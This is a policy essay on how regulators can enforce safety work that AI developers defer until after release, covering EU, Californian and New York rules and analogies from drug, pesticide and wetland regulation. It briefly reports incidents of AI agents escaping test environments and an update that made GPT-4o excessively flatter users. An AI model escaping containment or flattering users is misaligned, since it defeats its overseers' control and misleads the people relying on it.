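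A US official told reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter about Fable 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so Anthropic is not the only source for the order. The favourable verdict on the new safeguards has less support. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found them extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

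Companies also choose which promises to announce. If a developer planned a safeguard without announcing it, launched without it and then dropped the plan, outsiders would have no record of it. Without a public list of what developers owe, nobody can use the fairly good record in the table to calculate a completion rate like the one for drug trials.

### Can a release be undone?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists milder measures, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, filtering its answers or forbidding particular uses. Developers need to have these measures in place before an emergency. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it responded to an order aimed at some of them by switching the model off for everyone.

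Withdrawal also hurts people who rely on the model. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Steptoe advised businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single AI model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how much harder it becomes to withdraw a model over time. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users excessively, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. The reversal was easy because people had barely got used to the update and the older version was ready to replace it. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for 15 months, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February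 2026.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so the episode doesn't show that the company would restore a model it believed to be dangerous. But users protested even though a newer model was immediately available, and OpenAI reversed its decision faster than the FDA did over midodrine.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, even if it withdraws the model quickly. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The missing test was minor and the model was not very dangerous, but users had already copied the weights, and they posted them online again.

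In July 2025, Altman said OpenAI was postponing an open-weight model to run more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, 25 days after announcing the delay. Before the release, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try to do the same.

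## What does AI law allow to be finished after release?

European Union rules let a developer release an AI model up to three weeks before giving the regulator a full safety report, but the developer must finish the safety assessment before release. US state laws require developers to publish certain documents by launch day but allow some reports and outside audits to come later. Neither system makes developers wait for a regulator's approval, so they decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release.

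### What the EU Code of Practice defers

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must also test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, while UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

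The *Code of Practice*, whose final text Zacherl (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website, requires signatories to write a Model Report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. They must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay.

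The interim report contains two parts of the full one. Under Measure 7.2, the company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It also lists foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, and describes how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Under Measure 7.5, it reports anything about the model that changes AI risks more broadly, such as a design that makes powerful models much cheaper to train, or reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

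The company can submit the supporting evidence later, including the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a description of each safeguard and its limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For up to three weeks, the AI Office can therefore read the company's argument but has little evidence to check it against.

A signatory must finish the safety work itself before release. It must fully assess systemic risks, and Measure 4.2 lets it proceed only if it finds them acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Measure 7.6 applies the same rule to deliberate changes, such as giving a model new tools that materially increase what it can do. The signatory must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the change.

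The company may therefore delay delivering a document, and this delay carries little risk if the company has finished the analysis. Read literally, the Code requires the company to have created the full report before launch and lets it delay only sending it. In practice, the extra time is probably for writing up results.

### A release in February 2027

Suppose a signatory wants to release a frontier model in the EU on Tuesday 2 February 2027 and add a powerful new tool on 5 April.

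| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 19 January | The company has approved its safety framework, at least two weeks before launch |
| 2 February | The company has finished its full assessment and found the risks acceptable; it releases the model and sends the interim report |
| 23 February | The full Model Report reaches the AI Office |
| Before 5 April | The company assesses the model with the new tool and updates the report |
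| 5 April | The company releases the tool |

Measure 7.7 has no expiry clause, so if the full report has not arrived by 23 February, the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The interim report informs the regulator but does not protect users. However, if a company is often late, the AI Office may stop believing that it is acting in good faith, and the company could then lose the right to defer its next report.

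Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after launch, which would have missed this deadline by one day. The card was public, but a Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The timetable is looser when something unexpected undermines the company's safety argument. If outsiders find a way round the safeguards, the company should update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". Deadlines are firmer for serious incidents. A first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. Updates are then due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, but the Code sets no deadline for resolving the incident.

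### Has anyone used the deferral?

There is no public record of a company using the 15 days. This is weak evidence that none has, because the Code does not require the company or the AI Office to announce it.

Signatories hardly needed the exception in the first year. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the Commission's promise that, until 2 August 2026, it would not fault signatories for failing to implement every commitment immediately, but would assume good faith and help them reach full compliance. Writing in February 2026 in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph expected companies to start preparing their first Model Reports that spring, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

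That grace period deferred much more than Measure 7.7 did. It covered every commitment in the Code, lasted a year and required no interim report. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said the Commission had first offered it to developers in private meetings and acknowledged it only after press reports. The Commission had a reason to be generous because it wanted companies to sign. But it had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models before August 2026, and it was asking companies to follow an untested code.

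### What US states require by launch day

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that made it closely follow California's law.

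| | Must exist at launch | May follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Approved framework, completed risk assessment, finding that the risks are acceptable, interim report | Full Model Report, within 15 business days |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; public report with summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; changes to the framework within 30 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
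| New York RAISE | Broadly the same documents as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours |

California's SB 53 is stricter than the EU about when the safety report is due. A large developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new frontier model, with no equivalent of the EU's 15-business-day grace period. But the report can consist largely of summaries, and SB 53 has no general rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. New York's legislature passed such a rule in 2025 for models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it.

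SB 53 instead requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to make those promises vague. A company that writes "we will finish this test by 1 June" in its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million if it is late, while promising to "continue improving its tests" carries almost no risk. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed about what the framework's wording required.

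Developers can also change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. As worded, the law would apparently let a company loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model the next day, and explain the change on 31 March. The EU Code would make this harder because the company must approve its framework at least two weeks before launch and show any update to the AI Office within five business days.

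Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, but these don't begin until 2028. A model released in January 2027 could be in use for a year before an auditor examines the developer's work. That can be most of a model's commercial life, as OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, at least briefly, 15 months after its release. Giving auditors time to prepare is sensible because few have any experience of frontier models, but for the first models under the law, there will be only the developers' word that they comply.

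### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

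Outside audits could become a useful check, especially if companies publish the findings. But the accord gives no federal agency the power to delay a release or to punish a company that never appoints an auditor. Like the Seoul commitments, it depends on companies caring about their reputations, and it also depends on the president's continued interest.

Federal steps since then have not set conditions on release. A day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their victory makes a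 federal law somewhat more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### When the law itself is late

The EU has also delayed parts of the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anthropic therefore has until 2027 for Claude Opus 4, which launched in May 2025. OpenAI had to comply from the day it launched GPT-5, 7 August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

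The longer delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their main duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that amendments called the AI Omnibus moved this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Supporters of delay pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In 2025 the law firm King & Spalding had read the EU's refusal to "stop the clock" as a strong signal that it would not pause the Act for technical reasons, but the EU reversed its position within about a year. The same amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans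 non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban took effect earlier, on 2 December 2026.

Postponing a law does not impose conditions on any particular product. Suppose a company starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants in January 2027, and nobody has examined whether it is safe enough to use before the postponed rules apply in December. Until then, the company owes no safeguards under those rules, and no regulator is waiting for it to finish a specific piece of work. It could do nothing to prepare without missing a deadline. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, as they did before the postponement.

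The company may never have to do the work. Under the Act's transition rule, high-risk duties generally apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly, with exceptions for systems that public authorities use. By contrast, the missing study for a conditionally registered pesticide remains due for as long as the product is on sale. Postponing a law can be reasonable if nobody knows how to comply with it, but it does not create an obligation that anyone can later enforce.

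The later start date does not loosen the duties. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and according to Uuk they must finish this assessment before they begin using the system.

The 2027 date for older general-purpose models is closer to a deferred obligation, because it gives identifiable models a deadline. But lawmakers chose one date for every older model, and no regulator decided that two more years of using Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro posed an acceptable risk. A developer can also avoid the work by withdrawing a model before that date.

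### What regulators can do to developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and require corrections. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

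For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. That should be enough to get a document delivered. If finishing a Model Report on time costs an extra €2 million in staff time, a 1-in-300 chance of the full fine justifies the expense. The fine is a much weaker incentive when complying means a long delay. If waiting for a safeguard would cost the company €1 billion in lost sales, even a certain fine would be cheaper, and only the threat of having the model restricted or recalled could change the company's decision. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam similarly expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

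So far the Commission has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about complying.

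That second set shows how easily companies can fail to meet even a simple obligation. The summary follows an official template and had been compulsory for new models for a year. Some of the 30 companies may not have had to publish one yet, since those with only older models have until 2027. Arab48 notes that a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that the Commission always begins by requesting information and that formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar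 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

The Act's reach before release is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents. If he is right, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months with fewer duties than it would have at launch. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks cover part of that period.

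State penalties are much smaller. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation, the same as California, and at $3 million for later ones. Neither law allows a regulator to withdraw a model simply because a report is late. The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was far more forceful than anything in the state laws, but it did not enforce a promise Anthropic had made at launch.

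### Objections from companies and critics

Companies have objected mainly to the cost and uncertainty of the European rules. In July 2025, 46 chief executives asked the EU to pause the Act. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) opposed their campaign. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A stricter launch condition can also keep useful products from people. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by four large developers, notes that companies have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK or not at all. Such delays have several possible causes, including privacy law and ordinary business decisions, so they don't by themselves show that AI safety rules are responsible. Measure 7.7 is partly a response to this concern, since its stated purpose is to make it easier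 to put models on the market.

Critics object that the most important launch condition depends on the company's own judgement. Measure 4.2 forbids signatories from releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but the company defines "acceptable", chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

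The problem is clearest with biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Developers also pay less consistent attention to programmes that give trusted users fewer restrictions. Even with a complete report on the fifteenth day, the regulator could be unable to tell which of two models is more dangerous.

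The AI Office has limited this discretion in at least one respect. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it told signatories in July 2026 that they could rely on "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company loosen its safeguards when a competitor is less careful, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This allows less freedom than Anthropic gave itself in February, but it leaves open who decides what is exceptional.

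Checking all this will take staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its safety unit. Outsiders can help only in limited ways. An ordinary user who suspects that a safety report is missing cannot use the AI Office's public complaints tool, because it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Employees can report anonymously through a separate channel, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

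## What oversight would make a deferred obligation hold?

A deferred obligation is most likely to hold if permission to use the product expires automatically when the work is late. Under many arrangements, including Measure 7.7 of the EU Code, the product instead stays in use unless somebody acts. Making expiry the default is the most powerful of the nine tools described here, but it works badly alone, because somebody still has to know what "finished" means and check whether the company has finished the work.

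### A standard fixed before launch

A regulator can decide before launch what result the safety work must achieve to count as finished. Otherwise it may accept whatever the company has done by the due date. Writing the standard takes time, and a standard that is easy to measure may leave out what matters.

California courts have worked on this problem since the 1980s. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires a public agency to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, usually in an environmental impact report, and to adopt feasible measures to reduce serious effects. CEQA Developments' *Deferral Under CEQA* (2011) describes a tension between the law's requirements that the review be early and that it be detailed. This tempts agencies to approve a project and promise the details later.

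The case that set the limits concerned a private sewage treatment plant. Harold Miller wanted to build it to serve a 40-unit motel and a 120-seat restaurant in Gualala, a small coastal town, and to spray the treated water over a hillside. Mendocino County approved the plant without an environmental impact report. Because neighbours feared the water would run downhill, the county required Miller to commission two studies after approval, get county officials to accept them, and carry out whatever protective measures the drainage study recommended. One condition specified the answer in advance by calling for a study "which concludes that" the neighbours' sewage systems would not be harmed.

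The California Court of Appeal overturned the approval in *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988). It reasoned that a study done after approval would "inevitably have a diminished influence on decisionmaking", even if the study itself needed official approval. The county had also delegated its duty to investigate to the applicant, and the public would have had no chance to comment on the studies.

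The evidence already available shows why the order mattered. Before the county's final vote, Miller's engineer had calculated that the sprinklers would supply only 73% of the water that the plants and air could take up. But he assumed they would apply 0.16 inches a day, while the firm designing the plant expected about 0.33. At the higher rate, the hillside would receive about one and a half times as much water as it could lose. The court did not decide who was right, but it cited doubts about the engineer's figures as a reason for a fuller investigation.

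The court allowed some details to be settled later, but only with evidence that compliance was possible. It accepted conditions that the plant meet air and water quality standards, because the county had good reason to expect that the plant could. It rejected a similar condition on sludge because nobody had found a site in the county that would take it.

Courts later developed a test, which California added to its guidelines in December 2018. It appears in Guideline 15126.4 of the California Code of Regulations, *Consideration and Discussion of Mitigation Measures Proposed to Minimize Significant Effects*. An agency may settle the details of a protective measure after approval if settling them earlier is impractical. To do so, it must commit itself to the measure, adopt specific performance standards that fix the result but leave the method open, and identify the types of action that could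 feasibly meet those standards. The measure must also be fully enforceable, for instance through a permit condition.

Nossaman's *Double-Take*, a law firm's note on two rulings from 2012, describes a deferred obligation in northern California that held up in court. A county had put off choosing noise controls until neighbours complained, but the owner had to meet a performance standard whichever controls were chosen. Norton, Quass and Galey (2018) report a case in which a county promised to reduce air pollution to a "feasible" extent, and the court held that this was not a specific standard. The promise set no level that anyone could measure, whereas a neighbour with a sound meter can show that a noise limit has been broken.

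### How well the Californian rule works

A clear standard helps people win in court, but winning may not get the work done on time. When San Diego County adopted a new development plan in August 2011, it promised a climate plan within six months. The climate plan would contain enforceable cuts in greenhouse gas emissions of 17% from the county's own operations and 9% from the wider community by 2020. Partly because of this promise, the county could declare that it had dealt with the development plan's climate effects.

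In June 2012, more than four months late, San Diego County adopted a climate plan that, according to its own text, "does not ensure reductions". An environmental group sued, and the California Court of Appeal ruled against the county in *Sierra Club v. County of San Diego* (2014). The county's original promise contained numbers, so the judges could compare the plan with them.

The county adopted a replacement in February 2018, but a court found fault with the environmental report behind it. According to the County of San Diego's *2018 Climate Action Plan*, the county withdrew its approval in September 2020 and adopted another plan in September 2024, more than 12 years after the first due date and 4 years after the target year. The county kept carrying out the measures in the 2018 plan during the delay. The development plan stayed in force throughout, and the county lost little by being late.

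The only compliance rates close to this subject come from the federal rules that require builders who damage wetlands to create or restore others. Ambrose, Callaway and Lee (2007), in *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects Permitted Under Clean Water Act*, examined 143 Californian permits from 1991 to 2002. Builders met every condition in 46% of the assessable cases, and the average compliance score was 84%. Yet only 19% of the projects produced wetlands in the best ecological condition.

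The permits often specified little more than the area of wetland required. Builders delivered 417 of the 445 acres they owed, but whether a builder met the acreage requirement was almost unrelated to the health of the wetland. Builders mostly did what regulators measured, and an AI developer could likewise run a required number of tests without learning whether its safeguards work.

### Starting the work early

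A regulator can refuse permission until the owed work is under way. This deals with companies that lose interest in the work once they have a product to sell. Congress took this approach to drug trials in FDORA. The drawback is that the company has to spend money on work for a product it may never be allowed to sell.

Work that has started can still make little progress. Makena's second trial began before approval but finished more than five years late because so few women joined it. It is better to require the company to show that the slowest part of the work is progressing. For a drug trial, that means recruiting patients at the planned rate. For a safety test of an AI model, it could mean that the outside testers have signed a contract, received access and completed a trial run.

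### A cap on exposure

A cap on how much people may use the product before the work is finished protects the public even if the company misses every deadline. Suppose the harbour authority had allowed the battery ferry to make 2,400 crossings without its fire-extinguishing system, instead of allowing it to run for 120 days. The chance of a serious fire could then never exceed the 1 in 400 the authority accepted, however late the equipment arrived. A company that expected a delay could make the crossings last longer by running fewer each day.

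The unit used to set a cap has to match the risk. Counting ferry crossings suits a battery that might catch fire on any trip, but calendar time is better for a part that corrodes while the ferry is in port. A cap also reduces the product's benefits, and a small group of users may reveal little about rare problems. A cap is useless for downloadable model weights, because the developer cannot count what other people do with their copies.

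### Hold points

A hold point gives the company a reason to finish the safety work quickly, and nobody has to take a product away from the public. But idle staff and equipment can be very expensive, so the official who controls the hold point will come under pressure to lift it early.

In *East Oakland Stadium Alliance v. City of Oakland* (2023), a California court upheld the city's approval of a baseball stadium even though the plan to prevent a net increase in greenhouse gas emissions did not yet exist. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the city had committed itself by banning permits until the plan was in place. Another account of the case adds that the developer would have had to report every year and update the plan at each phase of building. The team announced a move to Las Vegas a few weeks after the ruling, so the city never had to decide whether to withhold a permit from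 a half-built stadium.

### An independent verifier

A verifier keeps the company from judging its own work. The regulator should choose the verifier and the company should pay in advance, because a laboratory that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The verifier also needs a deadline. EPA left a study of a pesticide's effects on honeybees unassessed for 11 years, and a company that has delivered its work should not have to wait that long for an answer.

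Independent checking costs money and gives outsiders access to confidential systems, but without it a regulator may miss violations. Ambrose and colleagues found that builders scored lowest, averaging 59%, on the conditions that required them to monitor their wetlands and send in reports. Files often contained no monitoring reports, and the researchers concluded that builders were breaking many kinds of condition without the regulator knowing.

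### A public register

A public register lists each open obligation with its original due date, any later date, the verifier and the current status. This prevents regulators from losing track of them, as EPA did with its conditional registrations. The same thing happened with wetlands, where Ambrose and colleagues looked for 429 permit files and could find only 257 "despite extensive efforts".

A register is cheap to run, but it can help attackers. Criminals can learn from an entry that a developer has not finished testing its filters against fraud, and so where to try. The regulator can publish that the test exists and when it is due, while keeping the methods and partial results confidential until the developer has fixed any weakness.

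### Money held as security

A company can deposit money that it loses automatically if it misses the deadline. In the incentive model, the owed work cost £40 million, and a company that skipped it after launch could expect to lose only £35 million. A deposit of just over £5 million would make doing the work cheaper than skipping it. If the work is a study with a 20% chance of ending the product, the deposit would have to exceed £105 million. At an interest rate of 8%, tying up that much money costs £8.4 million a year, which a small company might not be able to afford.

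The regulator should return the deposit when the study is complete, whatever the result. A company that would lose the money after a bad result would have another reason to avoid producing one.

Since 1977, US coal-mining companies seeking a permit have first had to provide a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. A deposit for an AI model could pay another laboratory to finish a test, provided that laboratory also had a right to use the model. But payment alone doesn't guarantee that the work is done well. Wetland builders scored 99% on conditions they could meet through a third party, often just by paying it, but the payment did not show that anyone had restored a healthy wetland.

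### Expiry and the EU's yearly renewal

With an expiry clause, the permission ends if no one acts, so a regulator who is short of staff or reluctant to upset customers no longer protects the company by doing nothing. But a minor delay or a slow official could then take a useful product off the market.

The European Union can grant conditional marketing authorisations for medicines that meet an unmet medical need but still lack full clinical data. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* makes each authorisation valid for one year. The company must complete its existing studies or run new ones to confirm that the benefits outweigh the risks, and apply for renewal six months before the authorisation expires.

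A scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency then has 90 days to give an opinion. PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, an entry in a glossary of medicines policy, says the committee must confirm the balance of benefit and risk and consider whether to keep or change each obligation and its date. The agency publishes the opinion, and one of its guidelines says the list of obligations must be public too. Once the missing data arrive, an ordinary authorisation can replace the conditional one.

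If the company applies on time, its authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, even if the year has run out. The regulation's stated reason is that medicines should leave the market only for reasons of public health. A company therefore loses its authorisation automatically if it forgets to apply, but not if its study is years late. US law has a similar general rule for companies that apply in time to renew a federal licence for a continuing activity, so Congress would probably need to write an exception if it wanted AI licences to expire while a renewal application was pending.

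The EU granted 30 conditional authorisations for medicines in the scheme's first ten years, to mid-2016. By then 11 had become ordinary authorisations, companies had withdrawn 2 for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The Commission had not revoked any. This may mean that regulators chose the medicines well, or that they found it hard to revoke an authorisation once they had granted it.

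Translarna, a drug for the fatal muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long it can take to refuse renewal of a conditional authorisation. The European Commission authorised it conditionally in 2014. When a trial missed its main goal the next year, the regulators renewed the authorisation and required another trial, which also failed to confirm a benefit. The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The company asked it to reconsider, patients' groups objected, and the Commission sent the question back for another review. The authorisation ended in March 2025, 18 months after the first recommendation against renewal and more than ten years after the drug went on sale.

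That was quicker than the 30 months the FDA needed for Makena, but the diseases and procedures were too different for a firm comparison. Unlike EPA's conditional registrations, the yearly renewal guaranteed that scientists regularly looked at the evidence, though it did not make the final decision automatic.

### A new decision for every extension

Extending the deadline should require a new decision by a named official, with published reasons and a safety claim covering the whole period since launch. Otherwise several short delays can add up to a risk that nobody has accepted, as happened with the ferry's overrun.

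When a regulator publishes its reasons for extending a deadline, outsiders can see what the argument leaves out, as they could when ASN changed the deadline for Flamanville's vessel head. Writing these reasons takes officials' time, and may become routine after a few renewals. The regulator can counter this by making each extension less attractive than the last, for example by allowing fewer users.

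### A condition for an invented AI release

An invented developer, Norvane, wants to release a hosted model. It has finished its tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the regulator has accepted the results. Outside testers have not finished checking the filters that block help with fraud. Norvane estimates that there is a 1 in 20 chance of a serious fraud over 6 million requests from vetted users, and the regulator accepts this. The terms are:

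1. **Work owed.** Testers from the Calder Laboratory make 400 separate attempts to get usable help with fraud, using methods that Norvane has not seen. The filters pass if no more than 3 attempts succeed.
2. **Start.** Before launch, Calder has access to the model and has completed a trial run.
3. **Users.** Up to 2,000 employees of organisations that Norvane has vetted may use the model. Together they may make up to 6 million requests.
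4. **Interim safeguard.** Norvane logs every request, and its staff review any sign of fraud within 24 hours.
5. **Verifier.** The regulator chooses Calder and Norvane pays it in advance. Calder records the result in a public register.
6. **Due date.** Calder must record a pass within 60 days of launch.
7. **Return to restricted access.** Only Norvane's safety staff and Calder's testers keep access after day 60, after the 6 millionth request, or from 24 hours after a failed result, whichever comes first. Norvane demonstrates before launch that it can make this change.
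8. **Extension.** Norvane may apply once, by day 45. The regulator publishes its decision and reasons. If it has not decided by day 60, access ends.
9. **Wider release.** Norvane may not add users beyond the 2,000 until Calder has recorded a pass.

The regulator wants to be confident that fewer than 2% of attempts would succeed, so the filters pass only if they let through 3 or fewer of the 400 attempts. A pass mark of 8, which is 2% of 400, would be too lenient because filters with a true failure rate of 2% would meet it more than half the time by chance. They would let through 3 or fewer only about 4% of the time. But good filters can also fail the stricter test. Filters with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about 43% of the time, so Norvane needs either filters with a failure rate well below 2% or a larger test.

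Norvane pays no deposit, because it would lose all its customers for the new model if it missed the date. It must keep its previous model running so that those customers could go back to it.

### Norvane asks for more time

On day 44 Norvane applies for another 30 days. The testers lost two weeks to a fault in the connection Norvane gave Calder, and they have completed 150 attempts, of which 1 succeeded. Norvane points out that this is a failure rate of only 0.7%. But with so few attempts, the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%, so the partial result cannot count as a pass.

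The regulator first has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Calder's records should show when the fault occurred and whether Norvane repaired it promptly. If Norvane instead moved its engineers to another product, the regulator should refuse the extension, because granting it would reward Norvane for the decision that caused the delay.

If the explanation holds up, the regulator can grant the 30 days without raising the limit of 6 million requests. Customers have made 3.6 million so far. At the same pace they would reach about 4.9 million by day 60, leaving 1.1 million for the extra 30 days, so average daily use would have to fall by more than half. Norvane keeps its product on the market but still has a strong reason to finish.

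The estimated chance of a serious fraud stays at about 1 in 20, but the extra month gives criminals more time to find and share ways around the filters. The regulator should either explain in its published reasons why it thinks this added risk is small, or lower the cap to compensate.

### Norvane fails the test

Suppose instead that Calder finishes on day 52, and 11 of its 400 attempts have succeeded. Norvane says most of the 11 involved crude scams and it can repair the filters within a week. Norvane may be right, but the regulator agreed the pass mark to avoid having this argument with a company that already has customers. Access ends within 24 hours. If day 60 had been the only date in the terms, Norvane could have kept selling the model for eight more days with filters it knew had failed.

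The terms also do not mention retests after a failure like this one. If Norvane could retest without limit, filters with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The regulator should allow at most two retests, each after a documented repair and with attempts that Norvane has not seen. If the attempts were reused, Norvane could train its filters to block the ones that had worked without fixing the wider weakness.

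Even a well-drafted condition cannot reverse a fraud that a customer has already committed, and Calder may not anticipate the method that criminals will use. The condition also requires someone with the power to impose it. Norvane could agree to similar terms in a contract with Calder and its customers, but the parties could later agree to change them.

### Licensing and safety cases for frontier models

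Several researchers have proposed giving regulators that power through licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes controls that grow stricter as models become more capable. Developers would first notify the government of very large training runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe, and might need approval before starting. At a further stage, a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could be released, and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

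A safety case would help a regulator decide what can wait. The developer divides the claim that a model is safe into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so the regulator can see which claims depend on any missing evidence. Norvane's fraud test supports a claim about one kind of moderate harm, and the rest of its case holds without the test. But if the claim that the model cannot help cause a mass-casualty attack depends on an unfinished test, the case does not yet support release.

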